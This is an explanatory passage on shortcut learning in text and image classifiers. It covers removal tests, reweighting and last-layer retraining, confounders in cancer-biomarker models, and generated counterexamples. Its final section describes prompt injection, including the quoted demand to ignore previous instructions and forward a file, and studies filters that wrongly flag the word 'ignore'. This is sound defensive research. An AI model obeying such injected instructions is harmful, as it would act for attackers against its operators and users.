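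But the failure of the top cue is weak evidence that the models ignore it. The cue occurs in only 1% of contradictions, which left 27 pairs for the test. The average change of −7.4 points was larger than for two cues that passed, but with so few pairs it wasn't statistically significant ($t = -1.64$ for one of the BERT models). An 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size at the 1% level would require about 120 pairs. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that the test was underpowered but still favour the view that neither model uses the cue. RoBERTa's result for "there is" followed by "no" is more convincing, with 78 pairs and a $t$ of −0.11.

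A developer would probably count the nine confirmed cues as three shortcuts, namely word overlap, negation and length. Three of the ten cues measure shared words in slightly different ways, and all six that go with contradictions involve negative or absolute words.

### Sentiment words and insults

The same procedure confirmed none of the cues it tested for sentiment. On two sets of film reviews, IMDB and SST-2, the statistical filter again produced ten cues for each, such as "stupid" for negative reviews and "superb" for positive ones, with average odds ratios of about 5. Thirteen of the 20 occurred often enough to test. Removing them changed BERT's probabilities by less than one point on average.

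Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because words like "superb" are part of what the task measures. A review that is still positive without the word "superb" must express praise in some other way, and BERT evidently recognised it. Ravuru and Srivastava tested one model with one seed, so the result might not hold for other classifiers. But it shows that the procedure can return an empty list, unlike the methods in *SHORTKIT-ML* that reported shortcuts in data that had none.

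On CivilComments, the dataset of online comments labelled toxic or not toxic, all ten cues passed on both models. Six of the cues contained names of demographic groups and together covered six of the eight groups that the dataset's annotators had marked by hand. The largest effect came from removing insults such as "idiot", which lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 66.8 points. Such insults are a good reason to label a comment toxic, so here the test proved that the classifier uses the feature, but not that the feature is a shortcut.

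### How far the edits can be trusted

An edit that accidentally changes the correct label would make a good classifier look as if it used a shortcut. A graduate-level reviewer therefore checked 100 accepted edits. The correct label was unchanged in 94 of them (45 of 50 for NLI and 49 of 50 for the comments), and the cue was gone in 98.

Even a 10% failure rate could matter for NLI. If the probability of "contradiction" rightly fell by 80 points on one edit in ten, the average would fall by eight points, about the whole effect measured for negation. The five failures were milder, such as "never" softened to "rarely". RoBERTa's results also provide a check, because it received the same edited sentences as BERT. If the edits had changed the labels, RoBERTa's predictions should have changed too, but they hardly did for the three cues that only BERT used.

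The code can also make the opposite error and miss a cue that remains in the text. In one of the published examples, the first sentence says that Hindu and Buddhist temples in Nepal may both take the form of a pagoda, and the second denies this with "neither" and "no one". The edited version denies it with "cannot" and "unknown". The code counted the negation as removed because its word list contains "can't" but not "cannot". A classifier that responds to negation in general would still detect it, so $\Delta p$ would understate how much the classifier relies on the cue.

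Under the standard procedure, one edit removed four overlapping cues. The effect credited to each cue therefore includes the effects of the others, and $\Delta p$ is an upper limit on what any one of them contributes. For the comments, Ravuru and Srivastava added a stricter test that removed one cue and kept the rest. On BERT, nine of the ten cues passed. Interjections failed, although they had shown a 24-point effect when removed together with other cues. For NLI, they only removed the cues together, so the small effects of the rarer negation patterns may come from negation itself.

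The procedure also can't find a cue that nobody can write as a short piece of code, which excludes most topics and styles, such as food as a cue for positive reviews. A language model can still edit such cues if a person names them first. In one task in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026), the cue is the gender of the person a text describes. The experimenters hide the text's words for lawyers and paralegals. To reverse the cue, the language model Claude Opus changes pronouns, titles, first names and even names inside e-mail addresses, because missing one of these would leave part of the cue in place. In another task, the cue is a sentence stating an opinion about a mathematical problem, and a program can delete exactly that sentence. The method applies such edits to incoming texts while the classifier is in use, instead of retraining it.

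### Giving rare groups more weight

Code that detects a cue can also sort the training examples into groups by label and cue, which several older remedies require. The simplest is group reweighting, which makes rare groups count for more in training without adding examples. The company has 475 messages in each of the two groups that follow the pattern and 25 in each of the two that don't. If each of the 50 conflict messages counts 19 times, all four groups have equal weight, and "immediately" no longer predicts the label in the weighted data.

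Group DRO goes further and adjusts the weights during training, so that the model always works hardest on whichever group it currently does worst on. It looks for the weights $\theta$ that minimise the loss $\ell$ in the worst group $g$:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(\theta; x, y) \mid g\right].$$

Sagawa and colleagues found that this fails when a large network trains until it fits even the conflict examples, because the loss is then near zero in all groups and there is no worst group left to improve. Multiplying that loss by 19 makes no difference either. The method worked once they stopped training early or penalised large weights more strongly than usual, raising worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks.

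Group DRO requires someone to record the cue for every training example. Just Train Twice (JTT), which Liu and colleagues published in 2021, avoids most of this work. It trains a model once, gives more weight to the examples that this model got wrong, and trains again. If the first model relies on a shortcut, the examples it got wrong should mostly be conflict examples. Developers still need group labels on a validation set to choose the settings, and mislabelled or difficult examples also get extra weight.

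### Retraining only the last layer

A neural network's last layer combines the features that the earlier layers compute into a decision. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) asked whether a model that relies on a shortcut lacks the intended features or has them but gives them too little weight.

A removal test on Waterbirds replaced the backgrounds of the test pictures with plain grey. This raised worst-group accuracy from 73.8% to 93.7% for an image model trained on the usual data, in which the background matched the bird 95% of the time. For a second model, which had seen no examples where bird and background conflicted, it rose from 38.4% to 94%. Both models had learned to recognise the birds almost as well as a model trained on grey backgrounds, which scored 95.5%, but the background overrode the evidence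 from the bird when it was present.

This leads to a remedy called deep feature reweighting (DFR). The developer trains the classifier as usual, freezes every layer but the last, and retrains the last layer from scratch on a small set in which all groups are the same size. This takes minutes, and only the small set needs group labels. The table gives worst-group accuracies that Kirichenko and colleagues reported in 2022 for models that are now old. CelebA is the collection of face photographs with few blond men.

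| Training method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.9% | 46.9% | 55.6% | 65.9% |
| JTT | 86.7% | 81.1% | 69.3% | 72.6% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 69.9% | 77.7% |
| DFR | 92.9% | 88.3% | 70.1% | 74.7% |

The improvement with DFR came with a drop in overall accuracy on CivilComments, from 92.1% to 87.2%. The method also requires that the model has already learned the intended features, since it only reweights them. On artificial images where a simple cue always matched the label and the intended feature was as hard to learn as the difference between cars and trucks, retraining the last layer could not recover the intended rule.

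Other researchers had found that retraining the last layer on held-out data helped even when that data was as unbalanced as the training set, which would have made group labels unnecessary. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* by varying the ratio of small to large groups from 1:20 to 1:1, separately for the original training and the retraining. Retraining gave substantial gains only when the retraining set was better balanced than the original training set. The methods that seemed to work without group labels had been improving the balance indirectly, for example by giving more weight to examples that the first model got wrong. So a developer who wants the full benefit needs to know the groups, and therefore the cue.

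### Reweighting with automatically detected cues

*UNMASK* supplies these groups without hand-labelling. It runs the code for each confirmed cue over the training data, takes the same number of examples from each combination of label and cue, and pools them. On CivilComments, DFR with these groups raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8% and RoBERTa's from 55.7% to 72.1%. Kirichenko and colleagues had reached 70.1% on BERT with hand-labelled groups, so the automatic groups worked about as well.

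The removal test's contribution to this is less clear. Using all ten cues instead of the nine that passed the stricter test gave 70.7% on BERT, a difference of about one point, while results varied by two or three points across seeds. RoBERTa did marginally better with all ten. Better candidates seem to have mattered more, since groups built from single words associated with the labels reached only 68.2%, even though they had passed the same statistical filter.

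For NLI, a different remedy, called a product of experts, worked best. It trains a simple model that sees only whether each cue is present, and combines that model's predictions with the main model's during training. The main model then gains little by learning what the cues already predict, and developers can discard the simple model afterwards. With extra weight for rare groups, this raised BERT's accuracy on the challenge set HANS from 52.4% to 65.0%, while lowering its accuracy on MNLI by less than 1.2 points. RoBERTa's accuracy on HANS rose from 74.5% to 78.6%. BERT still did badly when the second sentence was an unbroken run of words from the first but did not follow from it. It was right in only 19% of these cases, up from 1%.

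The two tasks rank the methods in opposite order, as BERT's worst-group accuracies show:

| Training method | MNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.1% | 59.0% |
| DFR | 37.9% | 71.8% |
| Product of experts with group weights | 73.2% | 64.7% |

Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that the NLI shortcuts are spread over three labels and too many sentence patterns for retraining the last layer to correct. That can't be the whole explanation, because Kirichenko and colleagues raised BERT's worst-group accuracy on the same dataset from 65.9% to 74.7% by retraining only the last layer. They balanced the data on one cue, the presence of negation words, whereas the automatic method pooled groups for nine overlapping cues. Hill and colleagues also saw worst-group accuracy on MNLI fall as the groups approached equal size, so strict balance may be a poor choice there. The settings also matter,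 since BERT's ordinary accuracy ranged from 51.5% to 79.7% depending on the seed when Ravuru and Srivastava used the original DFR recipe with their own groups.

The failure on MNLI also shows that a smaller $\Delta p$ does not prove a repair worked. DFR reduced the average effect of BERT's confirmed cues by about 62%, apparently in these same NLI experiments, but the model's worst-group accuracy collapsed. A classifier that becomes less certain about everything will also react less when a cue is removed. Developers should therefore repeat the removal test after retraining and also check accuracy on conflict examples.

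### Holding a confounder fixed

Pathologists grade a tumour by how abnormal its cells look under the microscope. Those abnormalities appear throughout the image, so nobody can remove the grade from a slide and leave the rest unchanged. If a classifier is supposed to detect a gene mutation that is more common in high-grade tumours, the grade is a confounder, a feature linked to the label that can let the classifier answer correctly without using any sign of the mutation itself.

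In an invented set of 200 tumours, 80 of the 100 high-grade tumours have the mutation, as do 20 of the 100 low-grade ones. A classifier that predicts the mutation from grade alone is right in 160 of the 200 cases, or 80%. A tester can expose this shortcut by looking only at the high-grade tumours. The classifier gives them all the same answer, so it can't distinguish the 80 with the mutation from the 20 without it.

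The tester needs to measure how well the classifier ranks the tumours, for example with AUC. The grade-only classifier has an AUC of 0.80 over all 200 tumours, but only 0.50, which is chance, within either grade. Plain accuracy would not show this, because calling every high-grade tumour mutated is still right 80% of the time.

In a 2026 study in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*, Muhammad Dawood, Fayyaz Minhas and colleagues applied this kind of test to classifiers that predict mutations and other molecular markers from slides of breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancers. Hospitals normally find these markers with laboratory tests, and the results influence which treatment a patient receives. The study included 8,221 patients, according to The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions?* (2026).

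Several classifiers had high overall accuracy but were substantially less accurate within subgroups, according to the University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk "shortcut learning" rather than detecting true biology*. The subgroups included high-grade breast cancers and tumours with microsatellite instability (MSI), a build-up of DNA errors caused by faulty repair. MSI often occurs with mutations in the gene BRAF, so a classifier can seem to detect BRAF mutations by detecting MSI. It will then fail on patients who have one without the other. The Pathologist reports similar drops in accuracy when the researchers grouped patients by the total number of mutations in the tumour.

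The researchers also compared the classifiers with a predictor that used only the pathologist's grade. On some tasks, the classifiers scored just over 80% and the grade alone about 75%, so a hospital that already records the grade would gain only about five points from the classifier. This comparison doesn't prove that the classifiers rely on grade, because two predictors can reach similar scores from different evidence. The drop in the classifiers' scores within grades is better evidence that they do.

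A drop within subgroups can have other causes, though. High-grade tumours may be harder to tell apart whatever features the classifier uses, and small subgroups give noisy results. A permutation test, which the researchers also recommend, can deal with the noise. In the invented example, the tester would shuffle the mutation labels separately within the high-grade and low-grade groups, recompute the AUC, and repeat this many times. Shuffling this way keeps the link between mutation and grade but removes every other link between the slide and the mutation. If the real AUC is no higher than most of the shuffled ones, there is no evidence that the classifier detects anything beyond grade.

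Holding the grade fixed can also remove legitimate evidence. If a mutation makes cells grow abnormally, some of the abnormality that pathologists grade is an effect of the mutation, and a classifier that uses it is relying partly on real evidence of the mutation. Whether the grade should count as a shortcut depends on what the hospital needs. A doctor choosing a drug that works only against a particular mutation needs to know which high-grade tumours have it, and a classifier that only recognises high-grade tumours can't distinguish those from the rest.

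## How are counterexamples generated, labelled and balanced?

The word "immediately" predicts the wrong label for only 50 of the company's 1,000 labelled messages. At that rate, the staff would have to label another 18,000 messages to find 900 more of these counterexamples. Generating them is faster, but generated messages can have wrong labels and can create new shortcuts.

### Three kinds of counterexample

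The staff can turn an existing message into a counterexample in three ways.

| Edit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Add the word, keep the label | Could you send last year's invoices when you have time? (not urgent) | Could you send last year's invoices when you have time? I don't need them immediately. (not urgent) |
| Remove the word, keep the label | The payment page is down, please fix it immediately. (urgent) | The payment page is down, please fix it. (urgent) |
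| Keep the word, change the meaning and the label | The payment page is down, please fix it immediately. (urgent) | The payment page was down, but you fixed it immediately. (not urgent) |

Adding "immediately" to a non-urgent message teaches the classifier that a message can contain the word without being urgent. Adding it to an urgent message doesn't work, because the result also fits the shortcut. Removing the word works only on urgent messages, where it teaches the classifier that a message can be urgent without it. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* defines an editor that makes both changes as a function $\tau(x, s)$, which takes a text $x$ and returns a version with the cue set to $s$ and the rest unchanged.

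Changing the meaning takes more care, because someone has to confirm that the new label is right. But it gives the classifier two messages that both contain "immediately" and differ almost only in whether the payment page still needs fixing. Because the rest of the message stays the same, as in a contrast set, this kind of edit also weakens cues that nobody has noticed.

### Balancing the four cells

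Suppose the staff first generate 450 non-urgent messages that contain "immediately", and then 450 urgent ones that don't.

| | Original data | After the first 450 | After the second 450 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent, with the word | 475 | 475 | 475 |
| Not urgent, with the word | 25 | 475 | 475 |
| Urgent, without the word | 25 | 25 | 475 |
| Not urgent, without the word | 475 | 475 | 475 |

After the first 450 counterexamples are added, half the messages with the word are urgent, but only 5% of those without it are. A classifier can therefore still mark every message without the word as not urgent and be right about 95% of them. A model that uses only the word would have an average training loss 19% lower than a model that uses only how common each label is, compared with 71% lower in the original data. The difference falls to zero only after the second 450 are added, when half the messages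 are urgent whether or not they contain the word.

Adding too many counterexamples can teach the classifier the opposite rule. With 1,400 generated non-urgent messages instead of 450, three-quarters of the messages containing "immediately" would be non-urgent, and the classifier could learn to treat the word as a sign that a message is not urgent.

The staff could also balance the data by rewriting all 1,000 messages so that each label changes but the word stays present or absent as before. The 475 urgent messages with the word would produce 475 non-urgent ones with it, and the 25 non-urgent messages with the word would produce 25 urgent ones with it. The messages without the word would be rewritten in the same way. With the originals included, there would be 500 messages for each combination of label and word presence.

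### The z-statistic

Counting four cells is enough for one known cue. To check every word in a dataset, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, used a z-statistic, which measures how far the labels that occur with a word depart from what chance would produce:

$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples that contain the word, $\hat{p}$ is the share of them with a given label, and $p_0$ is the expected share if the word carried no information, which is 0.5 for two equally common labels. In the original data, "immediately" occurs in 500 messages, 95% of them urgent, so $z \approx 20$. A word that occurs in four messages, all urgent, has a $z$ of only 2.

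After the first 450 additions, a test against an even split gives $z = 0$ for messages with the word but about −20 for messages without it. The staff should therefore test the word's absence as well as its presence.

Even a slight label imbalance is statistically significant for a frequent word. With two labels, a word that appears in $n$ examples reaches a given $z$ when the share of those examples with one label is $\hat{p} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{z}{2\sqrt{n}}$. Testing 28,000 words at the 1% level with a Bonferroni correction requires a $z$ of about 5. To be significant, a word in 100 examples must have the same label in 75% of them, but a word in 10,000 examples needs only 52.5%.

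Slight imbalances seem to affect models too. Gardner and colleagues examined SNLI, an NLI dataset based on image captions, and found that "for" and "to" had the highest $z$ of all words for the label "neutral". They also gave single words to a model fine-tuned on SNLI. For each label, the model's predicted probability was 8 to 15 percentage points higher on the words with the highest $z$ than on those with the lowest. One-word inputs are unnatural, so the effect in full sentences may differ.

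They argue that in a language-understanding task any association between a single word and a label is spurious. Even "amazing" in a film review counts, because a competent reader would judge the whole sentence. But they accept that the association is useful to someone who only wants to sort reviews. The company can use "outage" in the same way, so its staff shouldn't try to bring every word's $z$ to zero.

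### When do edits remove an association?

Suppose a batch of edits leaves the cue in place and changes the label with probability $s$, whatever the message is about. If a share $q$ of the messages with the cue were urgent before, the share among the edited messages is

$$q' = q(1-s) + (1-q)s.$$

With $q = 0.95$, the result is 0.95 if no label changes, 0.05 if every label changes, and 0.5 if half of them do. Gardner and colleagues proved a more general version that also covers edits that add or remove the cue. Unless the original data were already balanced, the only practical way to get balanced edits is to change the label about half the time. The proof assumes that edits to one word are independent of edits to other words and of changes to the label. Human editors can't meet that condition, so Gardner and colleagues offer the result as a guideline.

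They compared it with expert edits from the contrast sets described earlier. In a set of yes/no questions, the edits containing a typical word changed the label 43% of the time, and almost all the significant associations between words and labels disappeared. In the film reviews, every edit changed the label, and the edited reviews had about as many associations as the originals. This is probably because an editor who turns a negative review into a positive one deletes words like "dull" and adds words like "superb", which recreates the usual associations.

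The one-half guideline applies to the edited examples on their own. If the originals stay in the training set and each has one edited partner that keeps the cue, every edit should change the label. A label that accompanies the cue in 95% of the originals then accompanies it in 5% of the edits, for an average of 50%.

### From human editors to language models

Writing 900 counterexamples by hand would take 15 to 45 hours at the contrast-set experts' pace. People also repeat the same kinds of edits, and human edits with too little variety can strengthen existing cues or add new ones. *AutoCAD* (2022), a method for automatic editing, was partly a response to that finding.

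*Polyjuice* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021) automates the writing of counterexamples. It uses GPT-2, a small language model, fine-tuned on pairs of related sentences so that a user can choose where a sentence should change and how, for example by negation or insertion. This took around 70% less annotation effort than writing the edits by hand. Polyjuice doesn't aim for a particular label, so people still have to label its output.

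Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *DISCO*, gave the generator a target label. For natural language inference, their program splits the first sentence $P$ into phrases, blanks out one of them, and asks GPT-3 to fill the gap so that the pair gets a new label $l'$. Nobody knows in advance which phrase will change the label, so the program tries all of them and discards most of the results. A set of rules removes outputs that copy the prompt, repeat too many words from the second sentence $H$, or rely on common negation words. A second model, fine-tuned for the task, then measures how much the edited sentence $P'$ raises the probability of the target label:

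$$\Delta = p(l' \mid P', H) - p(l' \mid P, H).$$

The program keeps the edits with a large increase. This produced 75,000 examples that were much more varied than edits written by crowd workers, scoring 0.23 on a measure of overlap within a set, compared with 0.79 for the human edits.

Newer language models can rewrite a whole sentence from a plain instruction. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, listed the two-word phrases most strongly associated with each label in SNLI, such as "nobody is" with contradictions. These phrases were in the second sentence of each pair, so he had OpenAI's GPT-5 mini edit only the first. For example, the model edited a sentence about two boys on a trampoline to say they were "inside," so that it contradicted "The boys are outside." In his validation set, which paired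 each original with its edited version, 50% of the examples with "nobody is" were contradictions, compared with 100% in the original data.

*RAZOR* (Yang, Prenkaj and Kasneci, 2024) uses rewriting when nobody has identified the cue. It scores each text by how much its words and their positions differ from those of texts with other labels. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrites the highest-scoring texts, and the process repeats until the classes have similar surface features. Like *ShortcutProbe*, this method could remove legitimate evidence.

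### The generation loop

For the company's messages, a loop that combines these methods would work as follows:

1. Count the messages in the four cells and pick the smallest cell. This determines the label of the next message and whether it must contain "immediately".
2. Choose a message from the training data and ask a language model to edit it. The prompt might be: "Change as few words as possible so that this message can wait until next week. Keep the word 'immediately'."
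3. Check with code that the word is present or absent as required, and discard near-copies of earlier messages.
4. Ask a second model for the label without revealing the intended one. Reject the message if the two labels differ.
5. After a rejection, send the generator the reason and all its earlier attempts, and let it try again, up to five times. *UNMASK* does this so that the generator doesn't repeat an edit that has already failed.
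6. When all four cells are the same size, have a person label a random sample of the generated messages in each cell.

The counts in step 1 should include only accepted messages, because the checks may reject one kind more often than another. Gardner and colleagues analysed the same problem in people who collect data. If the checks reject a share $r$ of the non-urgent messages with the word and none of the urgent ones, a batch that started out balanced ends up with an urgent share of

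$$\frac{1}{2-r}.$$

With $r = 0.2$, this is 56%, and generating more messages in the same way doesn't reduce it.

The retries in step 5 also increase the chance of accepting a mislabelled counterexample. Suppose the generator can't make a particular message non-urgent, and the second model wrongly accepts one bad attempt in twenty. Over five attempts, the chance that it accepts one rises to 23%.

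### Who decides the label?

The simplest rule is to keep the original label when an edit only adds or removes the cue. This is usually right, but the reviewer who checked 100 of *UNMASK*'s edits found that six had changed the correct label. Code can't check whether a message is still urgent, only whether a word is present.

To check edits meant to change the label, Chen and colleagues had three crowd workers label each example in a sample and took the majority vote. The majority label matched the intended one in 83.1% of the generated examples and 82.6% of the human-written ones. Of the generated examples, 93.3% no longer had their original label, so many of those that missed the intended label had changed to a different one. GPT-3 did worse than people at producing contradictions, succeeding 76% of the time when the original label was "neutral", compared with 86% for people. Readers often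 disagree about labels in natural language inference, so the intended label is probably defensible for some of the 17% of generated examples where it didn't match the majority vote.

Replacing the crowd workers with a second model is cheaper but less reliable. In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge whether edits written by five of those models had changed the label. They then compared the share of changed labels according to each judge with the share according to 90 human participants. Even the best judges differed from the participants by an average of about 23 percentage points. Judges that came from a different model family than the generator and had not been fine-tuned on the dataset were most often the closest to the human figures.

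Judges that had been fine-tuned on the dataset did worst, although they had the highest scores on ordinary news articles. Wang and colleagues suggest data contamination as a possible reason. Another possible reason is that a judge fine-tuned on the same data has learned the same shortcuts. If the company used its current classifier as the judge, it would label most non-urgent messages containing "immediately" as urgent, and the loop would reject the examples it was meant to produce. The fine-tuned model that filters DISCO's output carries the same risk.

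The 23-point figure may exaggerate the problem, because the human labels were doubtful. The participants judged only 45 edits for each combination of generator, editing method and dataset, and they agreed with each other only moderately. They reported that every edit of an SNLI example had changed the label, which is hard to believe. Some edits fit no label well, and it is best to discard them. For example, one generator, editing a baseball report to make it business news, wrote that a pitcher had "struck out 14 deals".

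Adding counterexamples with wrong labels can lower a classifier's accuracy. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on 500 SNLI examples plus edited versions of them, and varied only the judge that labelled the edits. With edits from one generator, accuracy ranged from 51.9% to 65.3%, compared with 56.2% without edits. Some of this range may be due to chance, since results from so few training examples vary from run to run.

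Suppose that 10% of the company's 450 generated "non-urgent" messages with the word are really urgent. The training data would then contain 45 emergencies labelled as not urgent, more than the 25 non-urgent messages with the word that customers actually wrote. Training meant to remove the shortcut would also teach the classifier to ignore some emergencies.

### The generator's style as a new cue

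Text generated by a language model has recurring patterns, and a classifier can learn to rely on them. Suppose the generator opens 60% of its messages with "I hope this finds you well", while only five urgent and five non-urgent messages from customers contain that phrase. If the staff generate only the 450 non-urgent messages, the phrase will appear in 275 non-urgent messages and five urgent ones. Its $z$ will be about 16, so the staff will have created a new shortcut while weakening the original one. If they also generate the 450 urgent messages with the same model and a similar prompt, the phrase should appear in about 275 messages of each class, and $z$ should return to about zero.

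The evidence that this happens in practice is indirect. Zhou and colleagues planted imitated authors' styles in training data and showed that classifiers use style when it predicts the label. Human editors also leave traces. Chen and colleagues point out that crowd workers often produce a contradiction by just adding a negation, which reinforces an old shortcut. Ziegler suspected that Redwood's classifier had learned to recognise its contractors' writing.

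Román Jaimes's data could have the same problem. GPT-5 mini's edits are always labelled "follows" or "contradicts", never "neutral", so a classifier that learned to recognise sentences written by GPT-5 mini could rule out "neutral". His test on edited pairs would not reveal this, because its edits are never labelled "neutral" either.

Generating messages for both classes stops style alone from predicting the label, but style and cue together can still predict it. In the company's balanced data, all 450 generated messages with "immediately" are non-urgent, while 475 of the 500 customer messages with it are urgent. A classifier could label a message urgent if it looks human-written and contains the word, or if it looks generated and lacks the word. It would be right on 1,850 of the 1,900 training messages. In use, every message comes from a customer, so this classifier would make the same mistakes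 as it did before the generated messages were added.

The staff can prevent this by having the same model also reword messages that fit the shortcut, without changing the label or the word. If they replace 450 messages in each of the two large cells with reworded versions, every cell has 25 customer messages and 450 generated ones. Then neither the word, the style nor the combination of the two predicts the label. However, 95% of the training messages no longer sound like customers. A check that takes less work is to keep some of the 50 real conflict messages out of training and the generator's prompts and use them as a test, because a classifier that still follows the word in human messages will get them wrong.

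## How does the whole procedure run on a filter for prompt-injection attacks?

Several real filters that protect AI systems learned to treat the word "ignore" as a sign of an attack, a problem much like the company's trouble with "immediately." One research team followed this failure from the first false alarm to a retrained filter.

### Prompt injection and the filters against it

A language model receives its operator's instructions and the text it has to process in one stream of words, and it can't reliably tell the two apart. In a prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by writing text that the model takes for an instruction, such as a demand to ignore its previous instructions and forward a file. In a direct injection, the attacker types this text into the chat. In an indirect one, the attacker plants it in something the system will read later, such as a web page, an e-mail or a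 calendar entry.

Many developers put a small fine-tuned classifier in front of the language model and block whatever it flags as an attack. The main advantage of these filters is speed. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) reports about 15 milliseconds per text for a typical one, compared with almost eight seconds for GPT-4o doing the same job.

Researchers gave ProtectAIv2, then one of the best open filters, a programmer's question about whether he could ignore a warning in his code. The filter flagged it as an attack. Its attention weights, which indicate how much the model draws on each word, were concentrated on "ignore". Such weights can mislead in the same way as heatmaps, so they suggested but did not prove that "ignore" had caused the error.

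### From one word to a test set

Li and Liu then built a challenge set, called NotInject, in four steps:

1. **Rank the words.** They counted the words in a collection of attacks and in a collection of harmless prompts and ranked each list by frequency. For each word $w$ they computed $\Delta r(w) = R_b(w) - R_m(w)$, where $R_b$ is its rank in the harmless prompts and $R_m$ its rank in the attacks. A large positive value means that the word is much more prominent in attacks.
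2. **Refine the list.** GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, removed words that it didn't consider typical of attacks. Three people with security expertise scored the rest from 1 to 5, and words with an average above 3 stayed. This left 113 trigger words.
3. **Write sentences.** GPT-4o-mini wrote 113 harmless sentences with one trigger word each, 113 with two and 113 with three, 339 in all.
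4. **Check them.** A language model and then people looked for sentences that might be attacks after all.

Step 2 matters because the difference in rank favours rare words, as PMI does. If "ignore" ranks 3,000th in the harmless prompts and 50th in the attacks, its score is 2,950. A word that ranks 20,000th in the harmless prompts and 15,000th in the attacks scores 5,000, although it may occur only a few times in either collection.

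The table gives accuracy on NotInject, on other harmless text and on attacks, as measured in 2024. The first four filters are open models, and LakeraGuard is a commercial service. LlamaGuard3 is a larger model that screens for harmful content in general.

| Filter | NotInject | Other harmless text | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fmops | 5.6% | 34.6% | 93.5% |
| Deepset | 5.3% | 34.1% | 91.5% |
| PromptGuard | 0.9% | 26.8% | 97.1% |
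| ProtectAIv2 | 56.6% | 86.2% | 48.6% |
| LakeraGuard | 87.6% | 90.9% | 53.2% |
| LlamaGuard3 | 99.7% | 95.2% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.7% | 90.8% | 79.1% |

All four open filters scored below 60% on NotInject. Li and Liu call this close to random guessing, but that comparison doesn't help much because every sentence in NotInject is harmless, so a filter that flagged nothing would score 100%. LlamaGuard3 came close to 100% while missing most attacks.

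Fmops, Deepset and PromptGuard had the lowest scores, but they provide the weakest evidence of a shortcut because they also flagged about two-thirds or more of the other harmless texts. ProtectAIv2 gives clearer evidence, since its accuracy was about 30 points lower on NotInject than on other harmless text. It correctly labelled 76% of the sentences with one trigger word, 48% of those with two and 46% of those with three. Part of that decline may come from the subject matter, because 58 of the sentences with one trigger word are everyday questions, compared with 19 of those with three.

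Several newer models do much better. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that LLaDA-Guard flagged none of the sentences, while Qwen3Guard flagged 0% of those with one trigger word and 3.5% of those with three, and Granite flagged 1.8% and 10.6%. But as LlamaGuard3's result shows, a low rate on NotInject is useful only if the model also catches injections.

### The single-token check

For the repair, Li and Liu looked for the cues in a filter of their own, because using their list of 113 words would have meant training on the test. They fine-tuned DeBERTaV3-base, a small language model, on 20 public datasets and 435 attacks that GPT-4o-mini had written in formats such as JSON, tables and log files.

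They then fed this filter every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, one at a time. No single token can be an attack, so every flag was an error, and nobody had to label the inputs.

This check examines the trained model itself, unlike a word count. It could detect an association like the one between commands and verdicts in Fetterman's security model if that association depended on a single token, but it would miss a cue made of several tokens. For example, "previous instructions" could trigger a filter even if neither word does so alone. A token that the filter flags in isolation may also have little influence inside a sentence, as with the one-word inputs of Gardner and colleagues. Li and Liu could have settled this by removing the tokens from real sentences, but they report no such test on their own filter.

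A mistaken entry on the list does little damage. If the check wrongly picked out "book", the training data would gain a harmless sentence about books.

GPT-4o-mini then wrote about 1,000 harmless sentences, each containing one, two or three of the flagged tokens. A language model screened them for anything that looked like an attack. The published list of training data contains only 762, perhaps because the screening removed the rest. Li and Liu added these counterexamples to the training data and trained a new filter, InjecGuard, from scratch.

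### What the retraining changed

| Training data | NotInject | Other harmless text | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | 75.2% | 78.5% | 70.2% |
| The same and 435 generated attacks | 64.3% | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| All of these and 500 counterexamples | 74.6% | 82.2% | 80.6% |
| All of these and 1,000 counterexamples (InjecGuard) | 87.3% | 85.7% | 77.4% |
| All of these and 2,000 counterexamples | 92.6% | 86.0% | 71.1% |

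The 1,000 counterexamples raised accuracy on NotInject by 23 points and on other harmless text by more than four points. The filter also caught slightly more attacks than before. For comparison, Li and Liu applied an older remedy for shortcuts that Tianlu Wang and colleagues published in 2021. With that remedy, the filter reached nearly the same accuracy on NotInject, 86.7%, but caught only 65.5% of the attacks.

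Retraining from scratch made a large difference. Continuing to fine-tune the finished filter on the counterexamples raised accuracy on NotInject only from 64.3% to 68.1%. The filter may have memorised the new sentences individually while keeping a rule it had already learned.

Increasing the number of counterexamples from 1,000 to 2,000 raised the score on NotInject by five points but lowered the score on attacks by six. All the counterexamples are harmless texts *with* trigger words, so they fill only one of the four cells in the company's table. Nobody generated attacks without trigger words to balance them. Too many harmless examples with trigger words can teach the classifier the opposite rule, that these words mean a text is safe. It could then miss real attacks, because attackers do use "ignore", which makes the word weak but legitimate evidence of an attack.

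The best number of counterexamples therefore depends on which errors are worse. Li and Liu chose 1,000 because it gave the highest average of the three accuracies, but 2,000 was only 0.2 points behind, and a developer most worried about missed attacks would have chosen 500. They made this choice using the same test sets on which they report their results, so the published figures are probably a little too high.

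Adding 435 generated attacks lowered accuracy on NotInject by 11 points (second row of the table), a side effect to be expected from the earlier discussion of generated text. GPT-4o-mini wrote all of these attacks and the sentences in NotInject, so a filter that had learned to associate that model's style with attacks would flag more of those sentences. The attacks may also have contained more trigger words, and no experiment separates the two explanations.

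### How much of the gain carries over?

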